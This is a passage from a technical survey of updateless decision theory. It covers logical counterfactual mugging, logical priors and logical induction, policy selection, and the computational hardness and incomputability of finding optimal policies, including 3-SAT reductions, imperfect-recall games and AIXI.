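If Omega runs the program unaltered, the agent's best policy is to compute the digit and pay unless the result is 0. When the digit is 1, Omega's copy of the agent computes a 1 and pays, so the real agent receives $10,000. When the digit is 0, the agent refuses and loses nothing. At even odds this policy has an expected value of $5,000, which is $50 more than paying every time. Because the agent loses no money by acting on the calculation, its earlier and later selves prefer the same policy.

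Nesov's Omega alters the agent's program by replacing the result of the step that computes the digit with 0, then runs the rest. An agent that refuses to pay after finding a 0 will also refuse in the altered run, and so misses the prize when the digit is really 1. The best policy is again to pay regardless of what the calculation shows. Dai suggested that this version is really about an agent's uncertainty over its own program. An agent that computes a 0 can't tell whether it is the original or the altered copy, so it should act as if it did not know the digit. That gives it a reason to pay without treating an impossible world as possible.

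Replacing a result gives a clear answer only if the program uses the fact in an identifiable place. One reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Multiplying digit by digit gives 30 + 8 = 38, but multiplying in binary never uses the fact that 3 × 3 is 9, and still gives 39. Another reader asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega's "coin" is whether 0 is even. Nesov conceded that such a pervasive fact would be hard to alter, but thought the same idea applied. The reader concluded that the result would depend on arbitrary details of how Omega works. An agent that knew those details would want to rewrite itself to suit them, so no decision procedure could be reflectively stable across all such problems.

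A counterpossible is a supposition about what would follow from something logically impossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents embedded in their environments need a decision theory that can handle counterpossibles. A deterministic program returns only one output for a given input, so asking what would follow if it acted differently means supposing something impossible. They discuss one approach based on graphical models and another based on proof search.

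When the digit is 1, the statement "the digit is 0" is false and therefore implies anything, so one can prove both that the agent would pay if the digit were 0 and that it would refuse. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* proposed that Omega go by whichever statement has the shorter proof. If the agent's program plainly pays, the proof that it pays is short, while the proof that it refuses has to show that the digit is not 0. The rule fails when the digit's value is easy to prove. One reply was that this may not matter, because an agent that could easily have computed the digit beforehand would have had no reason to commit to paying.

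Another doubt is that Omega could look for a digit that it knows to be 0 and collect $100 from everyone who gives that digit even odds. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that Omega would have offered the game whatever the digit was. If Omega picks the position of the digit at random, that random choice replaces the coin toss and the problem is the original one again.

A further objection is that an updateless agent's prior can include impossible worlds. Computing a digit of π shows the agent that one of the worlds it had been counting was never possible, whereas seeing a coin land only shows it which of its worlds it is in. A commenter compared computing the digit to learning something new about one's own utility function, and thought the agent should probably refuse to pay. This explains why the agent might refuse after computing the digit, but the AI that writes P without knowing the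 digit still has a reason to make the agent pay.

### How much to compute first

An agent's prior over mathematical facts depends on how long the agent has thought before fixing it, as well as on its initial beliefs. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* starts from the judgement that a "stupid" agent, one that can't compute the digit, should agree to pay. But an agent that computed the digit before considering any policy would give no weight to the branch where it gets paid.

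| When the agent fixes its prior | What it can foresee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very early | Neither the digit nor what its policies lead to | It can't tell that a policy of paying wins the prize |
| In between | What its policies lead to, but not the digit | It pays |
| Late | Both | It gives the paid branch zero weight and refuses |

The middle stage may not exist. If Omega's workings are complicated and the digit is fairly easy to compute, the agent will know the digit before it understands what paying would achieve.

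*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes a similar choice for two agents with different goals who combine their utility functions in one AI. They could agree now on how much weight each function gets, but the weights would probably look wrong once they knew more mathematics, such as which combinations of utility are achievable. They could let the AI set the weights later, after it has done the calculations. Or they could bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

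### An agent that can simulate its predictor

An agent can do worse by thinking for too long, even when computing is free. Gary Drescher showed this with a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either a large closed box alone or both that box and a small one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected the agent to leave the small one. In Drescher's version, the predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much computing power it has, rather than simulating the agent. The agent, however, can fully simulate the predictor.

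The agent runs the simulation and finds out whether the large box is full. It then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes, because doing so brings $1,000 more in either case. The predictor can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves the large box empty. The agent gets $1,000, but it would have got $1,000,000 if it had predictably taken only the large box.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models the problem with two programs that search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory. ZFC can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, and finally nothing. It takes the first act for which it finds a proof.

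Suppose the agent reasons in ZFC and the predictor reasons in Peano arithmetic. The agent can prove that the predictor will fill the large box exactly when the agent leaves the small one. It therefore finds a proof that leaving the small box brings $1,000,000, and leaves the small box.

If the agent and the predictor swap axioms, the agent can work out the prediction by following the predictor's calculation, but it can't prove that the prediction will be right. If the predictor expects it to leave the small box, the agent proves that taking both brings $1,001,000. If the predictor expects it to take both, the agent proves that taking both brings $1,000, and finds no proof of anything better. The agent takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor can prove this, so it leaves the large box empty. One commenter thought that taking both might be right for an agent that can't be sure the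 predictor's axioms are consistent. He was still troubled that the agent can prove that leaving the small box would bring nothing, but can't prove that it would bring $1,000,000.

Readers of an earlier version wondered whether the agent could ignore proofs above a certain length. Both sides can see that relying on long proofs leads to an empty box, so the agent would do better to settle on a short one. But the decision procedures available then could not find a proof and decline to use it.

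### Thin priors and small priors

An agent that chose its policy before simulating the predictor would need beliefs that cover both possible contents of the large box. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, calls these missing beliefs a thin logical prior, and argues for them by extending the case for a fixed prior over coin tosses. An agent with limited computing power must also give weight to worlds that are in fact contradictory. It withdraws this weight as it computes, so it cares about different worlds before and after a calculation. It therefore has the same reason to bind itself against acting on the results of its own calculations as an updating agent has, before a coin toss, to bind itself against acting on the outcome. To remove that reason, it would need a fixed prior over mathematical facts.

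Benson-Tilsen wants such a prior to satisfy four conditions. Computing the prior in more detail should not bring in new mathematical facts, as it would if the prior began to penalise worlds for violating them. The prior should represent the consequences of different policies. It should let the agent benefit from later computations, however long they take. It should also be thin as well as small.

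A small prior, an idea Benson-Tilsen attributes to Paul Christiano, is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once. The agent uses them to decide which computations to run next, and the results determine what it does after that. This makes the agent stable in a fairly trivial way, since it keeps doing whatever seemed best at one moment, but it does little to help anyone predict the agent's behaviour. Benson-Tilsen hopes that a thin prior could serve as the agent's beliefs throughout its life, which would make its behaviour easier to analyse. A small prior would also be acceptable if it contained enough knowledge for the agent to learn from later computations and people understood it well enough.

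In Omega's game, a thin prior would keep the probability of each digit at one half however long the agent refined it, while describing in increasing detail what paying leads to if the digit is 0 and if it is 1. The prior may contain some mathematical facts from the start. If the digit's value is one of them, the agent will refuse to pay. Benson-Tilsen accepts this because only facts learned later make the agent unstable.

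In ordinary probability theory, the maximum entropy prior reflects the information we have and assumes nothing more. Benson-Tilsen asks for a counterpart that reflects only a given set of computed results. Mathematics alone may not be enough to define one, because what would follow from a false mathematical statement may depend partly on human judgement.

### How logical induction learns

The most developed theory of logical uncertainty doesn't yield a thin prior. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and refines these probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the algorithm as a stock market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.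 If the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 50% on a given day, traders can buy or sell its share for 50 cents that day.

The algorithm is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficient trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This condition forces prices to reflect patterns. If every third statement in a long series were true and its share kept selling for 50 cents, a trader could buy those shares and profit without limit. The price must therefore rise, often long before the inductor can check the statements. If the true statements seem to be scattered at random, prices settle near their overall frequency. For distant binary digits of π, which look like coin tosses, that frequency is about one half.

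An agent that conditions on tails can still work out what would have followed from heads, by returning to its original prior and conditioning on heads instead. It can't do the same with a logical inductor. After more thinking, some traders compute the digit and trade on the result. The price of "the digit is 1" falls from about 50 cents to almost nothing, although nobody has explicitly conditioned the market on the digit. Benson-Tilsen notes that one can't then get a sensible answer about what the market's prices would have been if the computation had come out the other way. Restoring the old prices would not help much, because it would also erase everything else the traders had learned.

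A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post thought this hidden learning was also a problem for Solomonoff's method, and a more urgent one for beliefs than for decisions. Some traders might have their own goals and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the market, much as the simulators of Adversaria would.

### Choosing a policy at an early stage

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) makes do without a thin prior. The agent runs a logical inductor to an early stage, f(n), where f(n) might be the logarithm of n. It uses the probabilities at that stage to choose a policy, and then runs the inductor on to stage n. The policy takes the later probabilities, P_n, as its input and returns an act. Without the technical details, the rule is

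π* = the policy π that maximises E_f(n)(U | the agent's policy is π), and act = π*(P_n).

The agent thus uses the results of longer thought the way UDT1.1 uses observations. It also occasionally tries random policies to learn their consequences.

An agent of this kind pays Omega if finding the digit takes more computation than the inductor has done by stage f(n). It also does well against the predictor it can simulate. Suppose the predictor runs the inductor to a stage g(n) between f(n) and n. The predictor can then work out which policy the agent has chosen, and it fills the large box if that policy is to leave the small one. By stage n the agent knows what is in the large box, but it still leaves the small one.

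In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if the agent's program will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It plants the flowers if it chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists. If it knows from the outset that it exists, through its axioms or its senses, this method may not work.

Choosing early does not help in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent gets 5 for staying on one side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely, but if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent had a proof that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only as an experiment, the troll would destroy the bridge, and the proof's conclusion would be true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can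 prove the statement. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0 and crosses only at random. A slower f only delays this. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Christiano doubted it.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it works only if f is chosen well. A slower-growing f makes the agent pay in muggings based on easier calculations, but it also makes the agent choose policies while it still takes crazier possibilities seriously. Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use stage f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but leave more of the decision to a very early stage that knows little. Demski preferred to look for a method that fits human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore.

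### Problems with early beliefs

By 2019 Demski was more doubtful. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs. An agent can postpone its choice by adopting the policy "think longer, then decide", but only if its early beliefs are good enough for it to recognize how unreliable they are.

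Choosing a policy early also makes it harder for agents to work together. Suppose a person plays Chicken against a program that can prove how she will act. She holds course, reasoning that the program will foresee this and swerve. The program could avoid losing this way by choosing its policy before examining hers. But if both players try to commit first, Demski says, they are in a race to make "the most uninformed decision". Each wants to know how the other will respond to its policy but must choose before finding out.

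Game theorists often explain how players reach an equilibrium by having them play repeatedly, or imagine doing so, and learn from the results. Two updateless agents that refuse to learn about each other can't reach one this way. They also can't rely on having the same prior. People usually have similar beliefs because they have spent a long time in the same world, and an agent that sets aside what it has learned loses this source of agreement.

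Demski still thought agents should be updateless about empirical facts, but no longer thought this made sense for logical ones. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently because he suspected there was no clear line between them. He suggested one possible approach, in which agents would learn when to behave updatelessly, without following a fixed prior.

### A prior for physics, learning for logic

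Vanessa Kosoy proposes fixing the prior only for physical facts, and so accepts the division between physical and mathematical facts that troubles Demski. Her agent would pay Omega after losing a coin toss, but would presumably refuse once it had learned the digit of π.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel develop a theory in which each hypothesis covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out, which helps locate the agent within it. Kosoy expresses the division through a no-regret condition, which requires, roughly, that an agent's average results approach the best it could have achieved. She expects this condition to imply something like Demski's Eventual Learning, under which an agent eventually takes every observation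 into account, but she has not yet proved it.

A learning approach can handle the predictor in Drescher's problem if the game repeats, because the agent can learn that taking both boxes leads to an empty box next time. An agent that cares very little about later rounds would still take both. One objection is that impatience can't fully explain taking both boxes, because if the agent and the predictor both think for long enough before the first round, the predictor may already be accurate, and an agent disposed to take both boxes loses $999,000 in that round alone.

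Under Kosoy's division, the AI that writes P also has a reason to make P pay, as long as the AI can bet on the digit but not compute it. The line between physics and logic can also depend on what an agent knows. Nesov's original coin is deterministic, so an agent that knew the laws of physics and the exact state of the world before the toss could calculate how it would land. For that agent, the result of the toss is a mathematical fact it has not yet worked out, like the digit of π.

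## Why the optimal policy is hard to compute

An updateless agent has to find the best policy under its prior, which can be hard for three reasons. There may be too many policies to compare one by one. The payoff of one decision may depend on the agent's other decisions, so it can't settle them separately. And there may be worlds whose weights or consequences no program can compute.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the search for the best option as brute force "for simplicity" and suggests that a real agent would use a cleverer method. How much such a method can achieve depends on which of these obstacles the agent faces.

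### Counting policies

Suppose that in each of ten rounds, an agent observes a yes or a no and then answers yes or no. There are two possible sequences of observations before its first answer, four before its second, and 1,024 before its tenth. A policy needs an entry for each sequence, which makes 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries. (It needs no separate entries for the agent's own earlier answers, because the policy already fixes them.) Each entry can be a yes or a no, so there are 2^2,046 policies, a number with 616 digits.

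No computer could list every possible policy, but the best one may still be easy to find. If the sum over worlds splits into a separate part for each observation, the agent can choose the act for each observation separately by comparing two options, which takes 4,092 calculations in total.

Dai's urn shows the same thing. The agent might have seen any of 671 records of colours before a draw, and it needs a prediction for each. If it rounds its predictions to the nearest tenth, it has 11^671 policies to choose from. Dai suggests that it could generate many policies at random and calculate the average score of each, but a random policy would almost never get all 671 predictions nearly right. However, the score is a sum over draws, so the agent can work out each prediction separately.

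An act may also change what happens later in the same world. The agent's situation then depends on its earlier answers as well as its observations, and ten rounds can produce 699,050 situations. The agent can still find the best answer in each one by starting with the last round and working backwards to the first.

The number of entries becomes a problem in longer tasks because it doubles with every round. A policy for thirty rounds needs about 2.1 billion entries, and one for a hundred rounds needs about 2.5 × 10^30, which is too many for the agent to write down.

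### A policy as a truth assignment

The next example shows how payoffs can tie decisions together. It uses 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem about variables that are each true or false. A clause joins three items with "or", where each item is a variable or its negation, as in "x or not y or z". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause in a given list true.

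Turn each of m clauses into a world, and give every world a prior weight of 1/m. In each world, someone asks the agent whether one of the clause's variables is true, without telling it which clause is involved. A predictor works out how the agent would have answered about the other two variables. It pays 1 if the three answers make the clause true, and nothing otherwise. A policy gives an answer for every variable, so it is a truth assignment, and

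EU(π) = (number of clauses that π makes true) / m.

Here is a case with three variables and four clauses:

| Clause | All answers "no" | "Yes" for x only | "Yes" for x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x or y or z | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| not x or y or z | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x or not y or z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x or y or not z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

An agent that plans to answer "no" every time gains nothing by changing any one answer. It has to change two to do better, so if it reconsiders its answers one at a time, it may stay at 3/4.

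Three variables allow eight policies, but 300 variables allow about 2 × 10^90. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have solutions that can be checked efficiently. 3-SAT is in NP because one can check an assignment by going through the clauses. It is also NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

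An agent that could find the best policy efficiently could also solve 3-SAT efficiently. It would turn the formula into worlds, find the best policy, and check whether that policy has value 1. Since 3-SAT is NP-hard, finding the best policy is too. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently, but nobody has proved it.

Even if the agent would accept a nearly optimal policy, finding one can be hard. If every clause has three different variables, an agent that tosses a coin for each answer satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because it fails a clause only when all three tosses go wrong. No policy does better on a formula containing all eight possible clauses on the same three variables, since every policy fails exactly one. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee beating 7/8 by any fixed margin,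 even on formulas that some assignment satisfies completely.

The value of a 7/8 guarantee depends on the payoffs. Suppose the predictor also fines the agent 7 whenever its answers fail the clause. Tossing coins is then worth 7/8 − 7/8 = 0 on average, while a policy that satisfies every clause is worth 1. Håstad's theorem implies that no efficient method can guarantee even 0.01 whenever a policy worth 1 exists.

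### The absent-minded driver as a polynomial

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same construction, with a forgetful player in place of the predictor. Chance picks a clause, and the player answers questions about its three variables one at a time, forgetting each time what came before. She therefore has to give the same answer about a variable wherever it comes up. An agent is in a similar position when a predictor runs a copy of it, because the copy follows the same policy and can't tell that it is a copy.

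When a player forgets, her expected utility is a polynomial in the probabilities that her policy gives to each act. The simplest example is the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell two exits apart and continues with probability p at each. His expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p − 3p². Its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the policy is worth 4/3. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he does best to randomise. The payoff includes p² because he uses the same entry of his policy twice on one journey.

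In a larger game, the expected utility has one term for each way the game can end, equal to the utility of that ending times the probabilities of all the acts and chance events that lead to it. Tewolde and colleagues also show how to turn any polynomial into a game. For 4p − 3p², a fair coin could decide whether the driver meets one junction or two. If he meets one, continuing is worth 8. If he meets two, continuing at both is worth −6. Leaving is always worth 0. His expected utility is ½ · 8p − ½ · 6p², which equals 4p − 3p². A method that found the best policy in every such game could therefore maximise any polynomial over the possible probabilities.

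Predictors fit this pattern when they behave as if they ran a fixed number of simulations. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives the example of Dorothea, who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora acts as if she simulated Dorothea three times, copied the majority choice with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6. In another version, Theodora cooperates with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). A finite number of simulations can approximate this function as closely as one likes but cannot reproduce it exactly.

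### What makes the polynomial hard to maximise

A polynomial in one variable is easy to maximize with calculus, but a polynomial in many variables can have a huge number of peaks. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected utility. This holds even for shallow game trees in which chance moves once, the player then chooses between two acts three times, and she never meets the same situation twice in one play. Such games always have an optimal deterministic policy, so the difficulty does not come from finding the right probabilities.

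The problem is also NP-hard when the player, like the driver, can't tell any of her decision points apart and has enough acts to choose from. An approximation method might still come within any chosen fraction ε of the range between the best and worst values, in time polynomial in the game's size and 1/ε. Tewolde and colleagues show that no such method exists for these games unless every problem in NP can be solved by a randomised algorithm that never makes mistakes and whose average running time is polynomial.

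According to Tewolde and colleagues, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a single player who remembers everything can find her best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. They also gave an early proof that the problem is NP-hard for a player who forgets. An updateless agent can face the same difficulty even with perfect memory, because a payoff may depend on its responses to different observations that it never makes in the same world.

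The exact version of the problem may be harder than any problem in NP. Hugo Gimbert and colleagues showed in 2020 that deciding whether a forgetful player can reach a given value is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The best policy may use irrational probabilities, which can't be written as a finite list of digits for someone to check.

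Allowing a small error avoids this complication but doesn't make the problem easy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that for any margin ε below 1/8, it is NP-complete to distinguish games where some policy is worth at least v from games where every policy is worth at most v − ε. (A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also in NP.) The limit of 1/8 is the gap that Håstad's theorem leaves in the 3-SAT illustration.

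An easier goal is to find a policy that passes the test of causal decision theory, under which the agent only checks whether changing its act once would help, with beliefs based on how often the policy brings it to each decision point. The 2023 paper proves that finding a policy that approximately passes this test is in the class continuous local search, provided that one can easily compute a minimum for how often the agent visits any situation it can reach. Roughly, these are problems that one can solve by following a smooth function uphill, though the climb may take a very long time. Such a problem can't be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

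Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this is a reason to prefer the causal standard, at least for some purposes. That standard is easier to meet partly because it is weaker. In the 3-SAT example, always answering "no" passes the causal test with an expected utility of 3/4, although other policies achieve 1. Finding the best policy that passes is still NP-hard, because the ex ante optimal policy always passes.

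### Problems with short descriptions

The results for game trees measure running time against the size of a complete list of the ways things can go, but a description of the problem is often much shorter. A few lines can describe a hundred rounds of yes-or-no observations, although a policy for them needs about 10^30 entries.

Computer scientists study such problems with Markov decision processes. A process moves between a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the agent's action. The agent collects rewards along the way. In the simplest version, the agent sees the current state. In a partially observable process, it sees only clues about the state. In a decentralised one, several agents with a common goal each see different clues.

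| Process | Who sees what | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observable | One agent sees the state | P-complete |
| Partially observable | One agent sees clues | PSPACE-complete |
| Decentralised and partially observable | Two or more agents see different clues | NEXP-complete |

"Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves the last result and credits the other two to a 1987 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. All three results concern tasks with fewer steps than the process has states.

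Some problems in NEXP provably have no efficient method, so the last row does not depend on the unproved belief that P ≠ NP. The best methods for the decentralised problem probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains the two jumps in difficulty. The first comes when an agent sees only clues about the present state, because the number of possible histories then grows exponentially. A single agent can still summarise its history in one set of beliefs about that state. The second jump comes when several agents have seen different things, because they have no common set of beliefs to plan from.

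The middle row applies to an updating agent with a good memory, so planning can be very hard for it too. An updateless agent may be closer to the last row, because its versions in different branches are like teammates that see different clues. Real teammates can avoid the difficulty if they can share every observation without penalty. But an agent that sees tails can't get a message from the version of itself that would have seen heads.

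Bernstein and colleagues' proof comes close to a problem for a single updateless agent. It starts with square tiles and rules about which tiles may stand side by side, which may stand one above the other, and which must fill the top left corner. The question is whether one can cover a floor of n by n squares without breaking a rule. They turn this into a task for two agents:

1. The process picks two squares of the floor at random.
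2. It tells each agent the position of one square, and each agent names a tile for it.
3. The agents lose 1 if their tiles break a rule, or if they name different tiles for the same square. Otherwise they lose nothing.

The agents can expect to lose nothing only if both follow the same complete and correct plan for the floor. If the floor is 1,024 squares wide, picking the two positions takes 40 steps, but a plan has 1,048,576 entries. Doubling the width adds four steps and makes the plan four times as long.

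A predictor could set this problem for one updateless agent by telling it one of two positions, predicting which tile it would have named for the other, and fining it 1 if the two tiles broke a rule. The agent's policy would then have to specify a tile for every position on the floor, even though the agent names only one.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

A proof of NP-hardness shows that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method works on every case. Most cases may still be easy, and so may the ones an agent actually meets. The counterfactual mugging has only two policies to compare. In 3-SAT, if no two clauses share a variable, the agent can satisfy each clause separately. SAT solvers routinely handle large formulas from engineering, although there are much smaller formulas they can't solve in practice.

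An agent may also know that one policy is better than another without knowing which is best. In the 3-SAT illustration, the agent can calculate a given policy's value in a single pass through the clauses. The difficulty of finding the best policy is therefore no objection to the claim that paying Omega is better than refusing. It does count against describing an agent as always following the best policy, if the agent has to find that policy in a realistic amount of time.

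Some kinds of structure can make the search much easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) studies decentralised problems in which each agent's actions affect only its own part of the process, or its observations depend only on that part. The complexity of these problems ranges from NEXP to P, and the paper gives two algorithms that solve useful classes of goal-directed tasks in polynomial time.

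Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, measure the relevant structure with a number k. It reflects how much a player can forget or, in a team, how much the members' information differs. They study games between two opposed sides, in which no player meets the same situation twice in one play. If the game has H nodes and at most b acts at each decision, they can represent a side's strategies with a structure whose size is at most proportional to

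H · (b + 1)^(k + 1).

With two acts, the factor multiplying H is 27 when k is 2, but more than 10 billion when k is 20. In their experiments, their method found equilibria much faster than earlier methods when k was low. They also prove that, if 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, no algorithm can solve the problem in time bounded by a function of k times a polynomial in H, even for a single player. If players on both sides can forget, finding their best strategies is complete for classes that researchers believe are harder than NP.

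For an updateless agent, this suggests that the difficulty of computing the optimal policy depends less on the number of possible observations than on how the agent's responses to them jointly affect its payoff. A million observations are manageable if the agent can choose its response to each one separately, but a few hundred may be too many if many predictors base payoffs on different combinations of those responses.

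Experiments show that the difficulty also arises outside contrived formulas. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on 61 problems, some random and others based on privacy rules or on testing AI agents in simulations. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best solution if it finishes, finished only on tiny cases. Methods that searched only for policies meeting the causal standard handled much larger ones.

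### Why no program can compute the universal prior

No computer can calculate the universal prior, which weights worlds by the lengths of the programs that produce them, however long it runs. In this respect the prior differs from a finite 3-SAT problem, which a computer with enough time could solve by trying every assignment.

A computer can approach these weights from below. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps, then the first three for three, and so on. Whenever a program produces the beginning of the history in question, the computer adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls, and it gets as close as one likes to the true weight. But the computer can't determine how close the total is, because a program that has produced nothing so far may still produce the history later.

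Suppose that, in the counterfactual mugging, the programs found on the first day give the asked branch a weight of 2^−12 and the paid branch a weight of 2^−20. The difference is eight bits, above the threshold of 6.64, so the agent should refuse. On the second day, a 15-bit program turns out to produce the paid branch. The difference falls to about three bits, so the agent should pay. On the third day, an 8-bit program produces the asked branch, so the agent should refuse again. Short programs can take an extremely long time to produce anything, so the agent can't be sure that the important ones have finished.

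The guarantee that makes the universal prior attractive also implies that no program can compute its forecasts. If one could, someone could write a second program that always outputs whichever bit the first gives the lower probability. The forecaster's loss would grow by about one bit or more with each bit of output, so its total loss would have no limit. But the second program would have some weight 2^−n, and the guarantee would then limit the forecaster's total loss on that program's output to n bits. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

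*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares several versions of the prior. The prior's forecasts are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer to get as close as one likes to the right one, but its output never reveals how close it is. One might want to exclude programs that produce part of a history and then stop adding to it, but for at least some reference machines the resulting prior is not even limit-computable, because running a program for a finite time cannot establish that it will keep adding to the history forever.

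Knowing the weights would not always be enough to compute the optimal policy. Suppose Omega's coin is fair, but Omega pays the $10,000 only after a certain computer program stops. The policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 if the program stops and −$50 if it doesn't. No general method can tell whether any given program stops, so none can choose the right policy for every version of this problem.

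Planning can also be incomputable because it has no time limit. Leike and Hutter cite work by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon, who showed that planning in partially observable processes is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, so no program can answer every such problem correctly. This holds even though each process has a finite description and known probabilities.

### What Leike and Hutter proved about AIXI

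AIXI combines a universal prior with unlimited planning. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute its policy, whichever universal machine defines the prior. Their proof has four steps, with rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Suppose that a program A computes AIXI's policy.
2. Define an environment that runs A to predict the agent. It gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what A prescribes, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does something else.
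3. This environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight w. If AIXI follows A there, it receives nothing but zeros, and in time it learns to expect almost nothing else.
4. The environment always agrees with what AIXI has seen, so AIXI values departing from A at w or more. Once it expects less than w from following A, its own rule requires it to depart, which contradicts the first step.

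If w is 0.001, for example, AIXI has to depart from A when its expected average reward falls below 0.001. A dogmatic prior uses the reverse kind of environment, one that punishes an agent for departing from a policy.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime, the best policy is a finite list of acts, and some program prints that list. But the theorem implies that no single program can take the lifetime as input and return the right list in every case.

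*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's acts as limit-computable, which would at least let a computer approach them. One of two complications Leike and Hutter found is that two acts may have exactly the same value. Either would then be a good choice, but more computation only brings the estimates of their values closer together and never establishes that the values are equal.

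The other complication is that environments may end. The original definition of AIXI's value over an infinite future counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one act gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and lets it continue without further reward. AIXI takes the second act, although the first gives a hundred times the reward. To apply this definition, an agent also has to know which histories never end.

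Leike and Hutter avoid the first complication by accepting any policy that always comes within some small margin ε of the best value. They avoid the second by counting every reward that the agent receives, whether or not the history continues. With both changes, a version of AIXI is limit-computable.

Even an approximately optimal policy can be impossible to compute. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives large weight to an environment in which the agent sees a number n and then chooses between two acts. The first gives a reward of 1/2 from then on. The second gives a reward of 1 from then on if the nth program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. An agent whose policy is always within 1/9 of the best must choose the second act exactly when the program halts. No program can determine this for every n, so no such agent is computable.

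Like the theorem about dogmatic priors, these results apply to an updateless agent with the same prior and environments. Adding worlds with cross-branch dependence keeps the environments that cause the problem and gives the agent more to calculate. An agent that approximates its best policy in this way can act at any time on its latest answer, so it may hand Omega $100 today and find, after another day of running programs, that it should have refused.

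## Approximating the optimal policy

An agent that can't compare every policy can start with one policy and look for small improvements. This often takes much less computation, but the agent may stop at a policy that is far from the best one.

### Improving one response at a time

In the simplest version of this method, the agent picks an observation and checks whether a different act there would raise expected utility under the prior, with the rest of the policy held fixed. If so, the agent makes the change and moves on to another observation. It stops when no single change helps.

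Suppose two copies of an agent see different numbers and each chooses A or B. The agent's utility is 2 if both choose B, 1 if both choose A, and 0 if they differ. If the agent starts with a policy under which both choose A, changing only one copy's choice lowers its utility from 1 to 0. A search that changes one choice at a time therefore stops there, although changing both would raise utility to 2.

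The agent can try several random starting points. If it always revises copy 1 first, half of the possible starting policies lead to B, so the chance that ten random starts all miss B is about one in a thousand. This works less well when the policy covers many such pairs. With 100 pairs, random starts lead to an average utility of 150 out of a possible 200, and the chance that any one start gets every pair right is 2^−100. The agent could solve each pair separately, but only if it knows that the pairs don't affect each other.

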